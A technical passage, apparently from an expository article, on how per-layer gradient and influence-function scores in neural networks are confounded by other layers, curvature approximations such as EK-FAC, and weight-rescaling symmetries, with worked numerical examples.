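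The formula for the unembedding's kernel implies that its overlap of 3.97 arose because the sum features dominated the activations entering it, so earlier layers had already computed them. Reading each row as that layer's part in the algorithm would wrongly suggest that the unembedding adds the numbers.

The scores for the MLP's two matrices need the same care in interpretation because they also depend on other layers. For the matrix out of the MLP, the kernel is the similarity matrix of the hidden units' outputs, multiplied by a constant that depends on the unembedding. For the matrix into the MLP, the kernel is the similarity matrix of the incoming activations, multiplied by a factor that depends on which hidden units are on for both inputs and on the weights after them.

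The table makes better sense as a series of snapshots of the activations. At the entrance to the MLP, the top patterns contain almost nothing of the sum features. At the hidden units, the sum features are strongly present. Between those two points lie only the matrix into the MLP and the nonlinear units, so this is probably where most of the combining happens. Yet the top patterns of that matrix's own kernel have an overlap of just 0.05 with the sum features. (Lin reports only the top five patterns there, so attention may already have computed a weaker version.)

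Lin repeated the experiment with four other random seeds and calls the pattern robust. The order of the features stayed the same, but most of the overlaps were weaker. At the unembedding, the top patterns captured 80%, 55%, 99% and 71% of the sum features. The 55% came from a network that answered only 67% of the test pairs correctly. At the matrix out of the MLP, the second group of patterns captured less than half of the sum features in two of the four runs.

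Confounding is just as plain in the two-layer network that Lin trained on the same task. Its hidden units square their sums, and the second layer's kernel for a single output is

$$K^{(2)}(x, x') = \sum_k \big(W^{(1)}x\big)_k^2\, \big(W^{(1)}x'\big)_k^2,$$

where $W^{(1)}$ is the first layer's weight matrix. The second layer's own weights don't appear at all.

### Grammar in Gemma-3-270M

Lin also looked for grammatical features in Gemma-3-270M, where there is no known algorithm to compare against. The data were 1,024 windows of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with 128 windows for each of eight parts of speech. In every window, the story's next word and the model's predicted word both had the chosen part of speech. A language-processing tool also labelled the predicted words with six other properties, such as plural or past tense.

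Lin compared the top 25 kernel patterns for the MLP output matrix in each of the 18 blocks with 25 directions from *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. Lin used half of the windows to choose the best direction for each property and the other half to test it. Lin measured the chance that a randomly chosen example with the property ranks above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

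The kernel's patterns scored higher than PCA's on 13 of the 14 properties, including nouns (0.994 against 0.964) and plurals (0.799 against 0.718). PCA scored higher only on the third person (0.859 against 0.841). For every property, the best kernel pattern came from one of layers 12 to 16.

By layer 12, a dozen blocks have already contributed to the activations, and the similarity of those activations is a factor in the kernel. Finding the best layer between 12 and 16 therefore doesn't show that Gemma computes grammar there. The best layer also changed when Lin drew new text windows for the same model. For verbs, it was layer 15 in the main experiment and layers 12, 16 and 14 in three repetitions. For nouns, it was layer 15 in the main experiment and layers 16, 16 and 12 in the repetitions.

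The comparison with PCA does not show how much the gradients themselves contribute. Lin applied PCA to the *residual stream*, the running total to which every block adds its results, whereas the kernel of the MLP's output matrix contains the outputs of the MLP's hidden units. Part of the kernel's advantage could therefore come from using different activations, and PCA on the hidden units would be a fairer baseline. Lin's caveat that the results are correlational also applies to Gemma.

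### When a layer matters but its score is low

Other layers and nonlinear units can also make an important layer look inactive, which is a *false negative*. One common cause is a closed gate. For example, when the version of the small network that replaces negative sums with zero receives the input $(1, -1)$, the first layer's sums are 2 and −1. The second unit outputs zero, and the network outputs 2. A small change to the second unit's weights leaves its sum negative, so the gradient for those weights is zero. But the unit still affects the result, since the output would be 1 without its gate, or 3 if we changed its weight from 1 to −1.

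Smooth functions cause the same problem less abruptly. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), moving an input from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened.

In a Transformer, attention weights can act as gates. If a head gives a token an attention weight $\alpha$ close to zero, the derivative of $\alpha$ with respect to the token's attention score is also about $\alpha$. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the weight becomes large only after the score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.001$ that is about 7, far outside the range where the gradient gives a good approximation. *AtP* (2024), which uses gradients to estimate how much each component of a language model matters, attributes many of its false negatives among queries and keys to this saturation of the attention weights.

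Backward signals can also cancel. A layer's results reach the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers, and the backward signal is the sum over all these paths. Suppose the direct path contributes 1 and a later layer contributes −0.9, giving a backward signal of 0.1. If the later layer's contribution changed to −0.5, the signal would be 0.5. If the signal changed this way for both examples, the earlier layer's score would rise 25-fold with no change to its weights. If the later layer is nonlinear, the effects of a larger change to the earlier layer may not cancel, so the signal can be near zero even when the earlier layer has a substantial effect. *AtP* reduces this problem by setting the gradient at a later layer to zero. In two of the worst cases it corrected, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect.

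Attribution patching uses the gradient with respect to a component's activation to predict the effect of swapping that activation for another. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how much later layers distort these predictions. They found that the main error comes from nonlinearities in the rest of the network. The network's total curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the predictions with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

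Their remedy is a *reliability score*, which divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the gradient estimate. A value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. They treat the score as infinite when the estimate is zero, so the estimate for a fully closed gate counts as unreliable. But the second-order correction is also zero in that case, so only an actual swap would reveal the effect.

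Confident predictions produce low scores in every layer if the score uses loss gradients. Suppose the original small network outputs the log-odds of the correct answer, which are 3 for $T$ and 2 for $A$. The model then gives the correct answers probabilities of 95% and 88%. Tripling $v$ in the output layer raises both probabilities above 99.7%. This change multiplies the first layer's score by nine, as before, if the score uses output gradients, but divides it by about 2,000 if the score uses loss gradients.

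Log-odds gradients avoid this shrinkage at the logits, but *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that they are not guaranteed to avoid it at the parameters. The layers between the logits and the parameters can still block the gradient.

A low score for a confident prediction isn't always a mistake, though. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) traces a model's grammatical preferences using pairs such as "noticed themselves" and "noticed herself". It uses a loss that gives little weight to pairs on which the model is already confident, because further training is less likely to affect them. This is reasonable for studying what training would change, but it would be a poor choice for finding the layers that a firmly established preference depends on.

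Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, compared gradient size with importance in small Transformers that reversed or sorted lists of numbers, each with four layers and four attention heads per layer. For each head and MLP, Ye measured the size of the loss gradient, which is essentially the square root of the influence score between a batch and itself. Ye compared this with the drop in accuracy after replacing the component's output with its average. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, and in one sorting network it was −0.18.

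In the sorting networks, the heads with small gradients and large effects were mostly in the last layer, where gradients were smallest on average. The second layer had the largest gradients and the most heads whose gradients seemed too large for their effects. But those heads compensated for one another. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Their large gradients were therefore less misleading than they seemed when heads were removed one at a time, and the low scores in the last layer are the clearer failure.

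### What a layer's kernel does describe

One-layer scores can still be right about sensitivity when they are confounded. If $W$ changes, the effect of training $v$ on $A$ changes too, and a measure of sensitivity has to reflect that. A layer's kernel describes the information available to the layer and how the output depends on the layer's results.

The activation factor describes the information available to the layer. If a linear layer's activations for two inputs are perpendicular, a gradient step on one input that changes only this layer's weights leaves the layer's output for the other unchanged. If the activations are nearly identical, the layer can hardly treat the inputs differently. The backward factor measures whether a change in the layer's output would move the model's outputs for both inputs the same way. This information is useful for deciding which layer to fine-tune, even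 if it originates in other layers.

Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) make suitable use of such scores in *Steering by Influence*. They steer a language model by shifting its activations at each layer towards those of texts that express a concept, giving more weight to texts with a high influence score at that layer. Their scores come from influence functions that ignore curvature between weight matrices. They interpret a text's score at a layer as a measure of how much the text contributes to the concept there.

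This reading is reasonable if "at that layer" refers to the activations there, because steering changes activations, whichever earlier layer produced them. Dixon and colleagues also standardise the scores within each layer, which removes differences in scale, such as the one caused by tripling $v$, but not changes in ranking, such as the one between $C$ and $D$. Their method did better than earlier steering methods of the same kind at suppressing toxic text, inducing concepts and increasing truthfulness. This is evidence that the scores pick out useful examples, but it doesn't show that the weights of a particular layer store the concept.

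### Checking where a score comes from

The easiest check is to look at the two factors separately before multiplying them. In the worked example, the output layer's backward factor is the same for $A$ and $B$, so its higher score for $A$ comes entirely from the activations. The raw inputs $A$ and $B$ are equally similar to $T$, so the difference must come from $W$.

We can rank a large set of training examples separately by the activation factor, the backward factor and the full score. If the activation factor alone nearly reproduces the full ranking, that ranking mainly reflects what earlier layers have computed. The backward factor is harder to interpret because a gate directly after the layer depends on the layer's own weights. We can compute the backward signal on both sides of the gate to see how much of the pattern the gate adds.

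A score for sequences is a sum over pairs of positions, so it can't generally be written as one activation factor times one backward factor. We can still set all the backward dot products to 1, recompute the sum and check whether the ranking changes, then do the same with the activation dot products.

Neighbouring layers provide a second check. If a pattern is equally strong in several adjacent layers, it gives no reason to single out one of them. In Lin's Transformer, the input features had overlaps of 3.86, 3.89 and 3.90 at three successive places, so reporting only one would have made that place look special. The point where a pattern first appears is more informative. Even then, the candidate source is the step just before those activations, while the high score may belong to the matrix after them.

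The third check is to repeat the calculation with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for methods that highlight the important parts of an input. The test randomises the network's layers either cumulatively or one at a time and compares the explanations before and after. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) applied it to measures that rank training examples. A measure passes if its rankings in a trained network correlate little with its rankings in a random one.

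Hanawa and colleagues found that gradient dot products, their cosine version and influence functions all passed when computed from the whole network's loss gradients. The plain dot product of the last hidden layer's activations failed. This dot product equals the last layer's kernel for a single logit, so a one-layer score of this kind may partly reproduce a ranking that an untrained network would also give. The cosine similarity of the same activations passed, and it ignores vector length, so differences in length are a likely cause of the failure.

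Passing this test shows that a score depends on training, but not which layers' training it depends on. To narrow it down, one can randomise the chosen layer, the layers before it and the layers after it in separate trials, recomputing the chosen layer's scores each time. Each trial needs several random draws, because a single draw may close many gates by chance. If the pattern remains when the chosen layer has new weights but disappears when earlier layers do, it came from the earlier layers. For the unembedding and a single logit, the formula already shows that the first trial would leave the kernel unchanged.

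## Curvature that links the layers

A plain gradient kernel splits exactly into one term per layer, but an influence function doesn't, because the inverse Hessian mixes the gradients of different layers. To get one score per layer, people usually set the curvature between layers to zero. This *block-diagonal approximation* makes influence functions practical to compute for large models, but it changes what each layer's score measures.

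### One parameter per layer

Take a network with two layers, one parameter in each, and the Hessian

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The training and test gradients are both $(1, 1)$, and we ignore the sign convention. Giving the training example slightly more weight pushes both parameters away from their current values until the curvature balances the push. Per unit of extra weight, the parameters shift by $a$ and $b$, where $2a + b = 1$ and $a + 2b = 1$.

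If we freeze the second layer, $b$ is zero and $a$ is 1/2, so the first layer's influence is 1/2. If both layers respond, $a$ and $b$ are both 1/3, so the first layer's influence is 1/3 and the total is 2/3. The block-diagonal approximation drops the two off-diagonal entries and gives each layer an influence of 1/2, for a total of 1.

| Number | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, second layer frozen | 1/2 | What would the example do if only the first layer could change? |
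| First layer's own shift, both layers responding | 1/3 | How much of the whole network's response comes from the change in the first layer? |
| Total, both layers responding | 2/3 | What would the example do if the whole network could change? |
| Block-diagonal sum | 1 | What do two separate retrainings, each with one layer frozen, add up to? |

No single retraining produces the sum of 1. The sum is too high here because a shift in either layer makes part of the other layer's shift unnecessary. If the off-diagonal entries were −1, each layer would shift by 1 and the total would be 2, but the block-diagonal sum would still be 1. The block-diagonal approximation can therefore overestimate or underestimate the total shift.

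The block-diagonal approximation can also miss an influence completely. Suppose the test gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the training gradient is $(0, 1)$. The training example pushes only the second parameter, which moves by 2/3, but the first parameter also moves by −1/3 because the curvature links the two. The full influence is therefore −1/3, while the block-diagonal influence is 0.

Which layer should get the −1/3? The first layer's change is what alters the test output, but the training example pushed only the second. In general, with $q$ for the test gradient and $r$ for the training gradient, the influence is a sum over pairs of layers:

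$$q^{\top} H^{-1} r = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} q_i^{\top} (H^{-1})_{ij}\, r_j.$$

We can group the terms by the layer that moves ($i$) or by the layer that the example pushes ($j$). Both groupings are exact, but they can give the same layer different scores, so anyone reporting the scores has to state which grouping they used.

The frozen-layer answer comes from inverting the first layer's block of $H$, which gives 1/2 in the example. A common mistake is to use the first layer's block of the inverse Hessian instead, which is 2/3. That value is the first layer's shift when only that layer is pushed and the second remains free to adjust.

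### Where the links come from

Influence calculations for neural networks often replace the Hessian with the *Gauss-Newton matrix* $G$, which treats the outputs as linear in the parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, write out the blocks that the block-diagonal approximation discards:

$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} J_i(x_k)^{\top} H^{(u)}_k J_j(x_k).$$

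Here $J_i(x_k)$ holds the derivatives of the outputs on training example $k$ with respect to layer $i$, and $H^{(u)}_k$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. With a single output and half the squared error as the loss, the block is the average product of the two layers' output gradients. Three training examples with output gradients $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ produce the matrix above if we sum instead of averaging. The off-diagonal 1 comes from the third example, the only one whose output both layers can change.

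This overlap is common, as the worked example with $f(x) = v \cdot (Wx)$ shows. Suppose the training set is $A$ and $B$, the loss is half the squared error, and we add 1 to every diagonal entry of the summed Gauss-Newton matrix. This addition is called *damping*, and it guarantees that the matrix has an inverse. The influences on the output for $T$, again leaving out signs and the size of the error, are:

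| Training input | Output layer alone | First layer alone | Block-diagonal sum | Full influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.86 |
| $B$ | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.75 |

Either layer could make most of the change by itself, so adding their separate effects counts much of it twice. As the damping approaches zero, each layer's separate effect approaches 1, as does the whole network's, but the block-diagonal sum approaches 2.

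The approximation also changes the layer shares. If we split the full influence according to each layer's own shift, the output layer's share for $A$ is 67%, the same as with plain dot products. With the block-diagonal scores, it is 55%. For $B$, the approximation raises the share from 33% to 43%. Both block-diagonal shares are closer to an even split because the scores measure each layer's gradients relative to that layer's own curvature.

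### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Even a single layer's block is far too large to invert directly. For the 768 × 3,072 MLP matrix in GPT-2, the block has about 5.6 trillion entries. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which researchers first developed for optimisation, replaces the block with two small matrices. EK-FAC, its eigenvalue-corrected version, then improves the fit. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied EK-FAC to language models. The calculation goes as follows:

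1. Replace the Hessian with $G + \lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is the damping. The Hessian of a large network may have no inverse, but the damped Gauss-Newton matrix always has one.
2. Set every block that links two different weight matrices to zero. This treats the gradients of different matrices as uncorrelated.
3. Run many texts through the model and record each matrix's activations $a$ and backward signals $\delta$. The backward signals must come from labels sampled from the model's own predictions, because the true labels would give a different matrix from $G$.
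4. Average $aa^{\top}$ to get a matrix $A$, and $\delta\delta^{\top}$ to get a matrix $S$. K-FAC approximates the block by the Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, which contains every entry of $A$ times every entry of $S$. This treats activations and backward signals as independent.
5. Invert $A$ and $S$ separately. For a gradient arranged as a matrix $V$, K-FAC's answer without damping is $S^{-1} V A^{-1}$. In the GPT-2 example the two matrices to invert have only 768 and 3,072 rows.
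6. For EK-FAC, combine the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ into a set of directions in weight space. K-FAC's curvature in each direction is a product of two eigenvalues. Replace it with the measured average squared gradient in that direction, then add the damping and divide.

An example with a single weight shows the error that step 6 corrects. Suppose the weight's activation is 2 and its backward signal is 0 on half of the inputs, and the values are swapped on the other half. The gradient is the product of the two, so it is always zero, and so is the true curvature. But the activation and the signal each have an average square of 2, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of $2 \cdot 2 = 4$. EK-FAC measures the squared gradient directly and gets 0.

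EK-FAC corrects only the size of the curvature along K-FAC's directions, and those directions may be wrong. It also leaves step 2 unchanged. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists zero correlation between layers among the assumptions that EK-FAC inherits from K-FAC. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) estimates how training examples interact, but still treats the curvature between layers as zero.

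For a gradient that is a single outer product, K-FAC without damping gives a one-layer score of

$$(\delta^{\top} S^{-1} \delta')\,(a^{\top} A^{-1} a').$$

This is the product from the plain gradient kernel with both dot products rescaled, so correcting for curvature this way doesn't remove confounding across layers.

### Layers and tokens in a 52-billion-parameter model

Grosse and colleagues studied four Transformers with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, far larger than the models in earlier influence-function work. They scored only the MLP weights and treated everything else as fixed. Once the blocks between matrices are zero, the influence splits into one term for each layer $\ell$ and training token $t$:

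$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} q_\ell^{\top} (\hat G_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1} r_{\ell,t}.$$

Here $\hat G_\ell$ is the EK-FAC approximation of the layer's block and $r_{\ell,t}$ is the part of the training gradient that arises at token $t$. A token's term also depends on other tokens, because its activations carry information from earlier tokens and its backward signal carries information from later ones. The token with the highest term is therefore not necessarily the one whose deletion would matter most. If attention gathers a sentence's meaning at the full stop, for example, the full stop may have a high term.

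Influence in the largest model was spread almost evenly across the layers when averaged over 50 queries and the 500 most influential texts for each. But for individual queries, it was concentrated in the upper layers for memorised quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation.

Grosse and colleagues then took the 10,000 texts with the highest influence for a query and ranked them again using only the lower, middle or upper layers. Texts that shared wording with the model's answer ranked higher when only the lower or upper layers were used. For a question about inflation, these texts contained the phrase "consumer price index". The top text for the middle layers lacked that phrase but discussed consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal income. The researchers conclude that the middle layers tend to carry the more abstract influence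 and connect this with earlier work that located knowledge in those layers.

The even spread of scores across layers probably depends a good deal on the block-diagonal approximation. Each layer's damping is set to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. If all the gradients in one layer were ten times as large, its curvature and damping would both be a hundred times as large, and its score would stay the same. Differences in gradient size between layers therefore cancel out, which removes one major source of unevenness before any text is scored.

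The finding about abstraction depends less on the curvature between layers. Each matrix's score estimates the text's effect if only that matrix could change, which is meaningful even when that curvature is large. The middle-layer ranking lists the texts with the largest summed effect when we retrain the middle matrices one at a time. The ranking might differ if all layers changed together, because the terms between layers can be as large as the others, or even make up the whole influence, as in the −1/3 case.

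The finding is also qualitative, illustrated with two queries. The candidate texts had already scored highly on the block-diagonal total, so the new rankings could not include texts that the total had missed. Activations near the input and backward signals near the output may also stay closer to individual words than those in the middle, which would produce the same pattern even if the middle weights did not store the abstract knowledge.

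Grosse and colleagues tested the accuracy of the total scores by comparing them with the results of further training on the extra example, with penalties that kept the model's weights and outputs near their current values. On models of up to 810 million parameters, EK-FAC matched these results about as well as LiSSA, a slower iterative method that doesn't set the curvature between layers to zero. Both did better than plain gradient dot products. This suggests that leaving out the curvature between layers reduces the accuracy of the totals only slightly, although LiSSA has errors of its own. The test measured correlation, which would not detect totals that were too high by the same factor for every example, and it did not cover the division among layers.

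### What the missing curvature adds

Hong and colleagues measured directly how much accuracy influence scores lose without the curvature between layers, using networks small enough for exact calculation. They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 tiny images of handwritten digits, then simplified the Hessian in stages, first to the Gauss-Newton matrix, then to its diagonal blocks, then to EK-FAC and finally to K-FAC. To test the scores, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 networks on each. They measured accuracy as the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. The table shows how much of the total decline in accuracy from the exact Hessian to K-FAC came from dropping the curvature between layers.

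| Network | Share of the curvature error | Share of the lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 1, 100 epochs | 7% | 9% |
| Depth 4, 100 epochs | 9% | 25% |
| Depth 8, 10 epochs | 7% | 13% |
| Depth 8, 100 epochs | 13% | 26% |
| Depth 8, 1,000 epochs | 8% | 47% |

All of these networks had 16 units per layer. Dropping the links harmed the influence scores more than its small share of the curvature error would suggest. The 47% should be interpreted with some caution, because the gap between the methods had narrowed by 1,000 epochs and there was less accuracy to lose. Depth isn't the only factor. In wider networks of depth 1, with 32, 64 and 128 units, dropping the links accounted for 47%, 25% and 43% of the lost accuracy.

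These results don't transfer easily to language models, since the experiments included no Transformers. Hong and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, in randomly initialised networks with one hidden layer, the blocks between layers become relatively small as the number of outputs grows. This is encouraging for language models, which have tens of thousands of outputs. But language models are also deep, and in the digit networks the relative size of these blocks increased strongly with depth.

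One remedy is to use EK-FAC as a starting point and correct it. Hong and colleagues do this in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* with an iterative method called ASTRA, which they report is more accurate than EK-FAC alone. The two-parameter example illustrates the principle. Multiplying the block-diagonal shifts of $(1/2, 1/2)$ by the full $H$ gives $(3/2, 3/2)$ instead of the training gradient $(1, 1)$, so the shifts are too large. Repeatedly correcting them using the diagonal blocks changes the total influence from 1 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and it converges to 2/3.

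Such a method gives the shift in the whole network's parameters, which we can then split by layer. The dot product of each layer's shift with that layer's test gradient is the layer's contribution, and these contributions add up to the total influence. This is a better basis for dividing influence among layers than the block-diagonal scores.

The blocks set to zero may also contain information about which parts of the model work together. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied pairs of attention heads and MLPs in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model. They used a measure of how much the model's predictions change, and compared its rise when both components change with the sum of its rises when each changes alone. The leading term of the difference is the curvature block between the two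 components. In the two-parameter example, moving either parameter by 1 raises the quadratic loss by 1 and moving both raises it by 3, so the difference is 1. They report that this curvature tracks how the effects of removing two components interact.

### Sampling nearby weights

Sampling avoids the inverse Hessian altogether. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, make many small random changes to a trained network's weights and record the loss on every example each time. The *loss kernel* of two examples is the covariance of their losses:

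$$K(z, z') = \mathrm{Cov}_{w}\big[\ell(z; w),\, \ell(z'; w)\big].$$

A high value means that the same changes in the weights tend to raise both losses or lower both. The sampling method produces these changes by taking gradient steps on the training loss, adding noise at each step and pulling the weights back towards their trained values. It therefore favours weights that are close to those values and still have a low loss.

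Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use the negative of this covariance as an influence score. They show that its leading term is the ordinary influence function with damping. If the training loss is quadratic and we ignore the pull, the sampled weights in the two-parameter example have covariance

$$H^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

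When both gradients are $(1, 1)$, both losses change by the sum of the two parameter changes. The variance of that sum is $2/3 + 2/3 - 2/3 = 2/3$, which equals the full influence. With gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the covariance is $-1/3$, which also equals the full influence. The samples include the links between layers, so nobody has to compute them.

Restricting the loss kernel to one layer could mean several things, and each gives a different number for the first layer:

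- Vary only the first layer and keep the second at its trained value. The covariance is 1/2, the frozen-layer influence.
- Vary both layers, but reset the second to its trained value when computing the test loss. The covariance is 1/3, the first layer's own shift.
- Vary both layers, but reset the second when computing either loss. The covariance is 2/3, the first layer's block of the inverse Hessian.

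Adam and colleagues define the kernel for all weights together. Kreer and colleagues note that their score can be restricted to a subset of the weights, for example to match the layers that EK-FAC covers. Anyone who reports such a score should state which weights varied and which weights each loss used.

Sampling can detect some effects that gradients miss, because its weight changes have a finite size. For example, a random change may switch on a unit whose summed input is slightly below zero. However, sampling does not remove confounding across layers, even when it varies only one layer.

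As a test, Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer Transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with separate input symbols for the two tasks. In theory, the covariance between examples from different tasks is zero if the tasks share no weights. The measured covariances between tasks clustered around zero, and those within a task were much larger. This agrees with the theory, but the authors had no independent evidence that the network used separate weights. They describe the kernel as a source of hypotheses because it measures correlation, not causation.

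The strength of the pull is hard to set in large models. Ji and colleagues found that the standard setting in Pythia-1B moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions left the samples almost unaffected by the training loss. In that case the weights vary independently and by equal amounts, so to first order the loss kernel is proportional to the plain dot product of loss gradients. The kernel then splits by layer again, but only because it no longer includes the curvature.

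### Susceptibilities

*Susceptibilities* use the same kind of sampling to connect data with a chosen component, such as an attention head. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how a quantity confined to one component would respond to a small shift in the training data, such as more computer code. For a component $C$, with $u$ for all the weights outside it, that quantity is

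$$\phi_C(w) = \delta(u - u^*)\,\big[L(w) - L(w^*)\big].$$

The delta function restricts it to cases in which every outside weight has its trained value $u^*$. What remains is the rise in the overall loss $L$ when only the component changes. The susceptibility to a particular next token $y$ after a text $x$ is then

$$\chi^{C}_{(x,y)} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{(x,y)} - L\big],$$

where $\ell_{(x,y)}$ is the loss on that token. After subtracting the component's average, Baker and colleagues read a negative value as a sign that the component helps to predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses the token.

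A susceptibility therefore relates one example to one component, whereas a one-layer influence score relates two examples through one layer. The covariance that defines a susceptibility includes the average token loss over samples in which all the weights vary, so a susceptibility isn't purely a frozen-layer quantity.

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a Transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Patterns in the susceptibilities separated the *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, from heads with other roles. But most of the variation was common to the heads. A single pattern explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the differences between heads were in the small remainder.

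The susceptibilities also had almost no correlation with how much removing a head changed a token's loss. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that the method provides new information. It also means a large susceptibility is a poor predictor of the effect of removing the head.

Two papers from 2026 build on the same definition. *Towards Spectroscopy* gives each token a list of susceptibilities, one per component, and groups tokens with similar lists. *Patterning* extends the measure from single tokens to sets of texts and next tokens that share a pattern.

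Ji and colleagues point out that earlier work of this kind on large language models had no independently identified mechanism to compare with. They therefore used interventions to identify the components Pythia-1B uses to match brackets, and measured the curvature of all 144 attention heads and MLPs at 154 training checkpoints, one component at a time. Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its causal effect (median partial rank correlation 0.51). But most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, so it gives only limited support for singling out one component.

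## Making scores comparable between layers

Plain gradient scores can't be compared directly between layers because they aren't on a common scale. The size of one layer's gradient depends on the size of the weights in the other layers, so two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have very different layer shares.

### One function, many layer shares

In the worked example, $f(x) = v \cdot (Wx)$ with $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 1)$. Doubling $W$ and halving $v$ leaves $f(x)$ unchanged for every input. But the inputs to the output layer double, so its scores rise fourfold, and the backward signal to the first layer halves, so its scores fall to a quarter.

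| Network (all compute the same function) | Output layer's scores for $A$ and $B$ | First layer's scores for $A$ and $B$ | Output layer's share for $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 67% and 33% |
| $W$ doubled, $v$ halved | 16 and 4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 97% and 89% |
| $W$ halved, $v$ doubled | 1 and 0.25 | 8 and 8 | 11% and 3% |
| Only the first hidden unit rescaled: $W = \mathrm{diag}(1, 1)$, $v = (2, 1)$ | 1 and 1 | 5 and 5 | 17% and 17% |

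Multiplying $W$ by $c$ and dividing $v$ by $c$ gives the output layer a share of $2c^4/(2c^4 + 1)$ for $A$, so a suitable $c$ can produce any share between 0 and 100%.

Rankings can change too. In the last row, the output layer's score no longer ranks $A$ above $B$. Rescaling further, to $W = \mathrm{diag}(½, 1)$ and $v = (4, 1)$, puts $B$ ahead by 1 to 0.25. Even the ranking by the whole network's score depends on scale. The training input $(0, 3)$ scores 9 to $A$'s 6 in the original network, but 13.5 to $A$'s 16.5 once $W$ is doubled and $v$ halved.

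The output layer accounts for 67% of the influence of $A$ in one network, but 97% and 11% in others with identical outputs, so a layer's share can't be a property of the function the network computes.

The shares still correctly describe the effect of training each layer. In the network with $W$ doubled, adding 0.01 times the gradient for $A$ to the output layer alone raises the output on $T$ from 3 to 3.16, while the same step on the first layer alone raises it to 3.005. These increases are 0.01 times the layers' scores of 16 and 0.5. The networks in the table produce the same outputs now, but their outputs would differ after one step of gradient descent.

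Two networks that compute the same function before and after training can still learn different hidden units, depending on how they balance input and output weights. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) starts eight hidden units with the same direction and the same contribution to the output, then trains them to imitate a single target unit. (A ReLU is a unit that replaces a negative sum with zero.) If all eight have the same balance between input and output weights, they all learn the target's direction and contribute equally to the output. If one unit has a large output weight and small input weights, and the other seven have the reverse, only that unit learns the target and the contributions of the others vanish. The large output weight gives the unit's input weights larger gradients, so it turns towards the target faster and leaves the others little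 error to learn from.

Wang's proof covers normally distributed inputs, one target and a sufficiently large imbalance. In experiments with two targets, moving the favourable balance from one pair of units to another changed which units learned the targets, with all 20 random seeds.

When gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the squared output weight of each such unit minus the squared length of its input weights stays constant. Part of a trained network's layer share may therefore be left over from its initial weights. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, gradually removes this difference.

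### Deeper networks and Transformers

The same freedom exists in ReLU networks of any depth without normalisation layers. Wang proves that dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by $\rho$ and multiplying its outgoing weights by $\rho$ leaves the network's function unchanged. This multiplies the gradients for the incoming weights and bias by $\rho$, divides those for the outgoing weights by $\rho$, and leaves all other gradients the same. Scores change by the square of these factors. Each unit can have its own $\rho$, as *Path-conditioned training* (2026) sets out, so a large network has thousands of independent ways to move score between layers.

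Other measures computed from weights have the same weakness. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that this weakness has undermined attempts to use the Hessian to measure how flat the loss is. According to *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024), a bound on the difference between two networks' outputs can become arbitrarily loose if it uses the ordinary distance between their weights.

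This problem also occurs in transformers without ReLUs. In Llama's MLPs, the up matrix's output enters the hidden units only as a multiplier, so we can divide the up matrix by 5 and multiply the down matrix by 5 without changing the function. For plain gradient dot products, this divides the down matrix's score by 25 and multiplies the up matrix's score by 25. That would be enough to remove most of the gap that Hu and colleagues found between the down and value matrices in Llama-3.2-1B. We can rescale the value and output matrices of an attention head in the same way.

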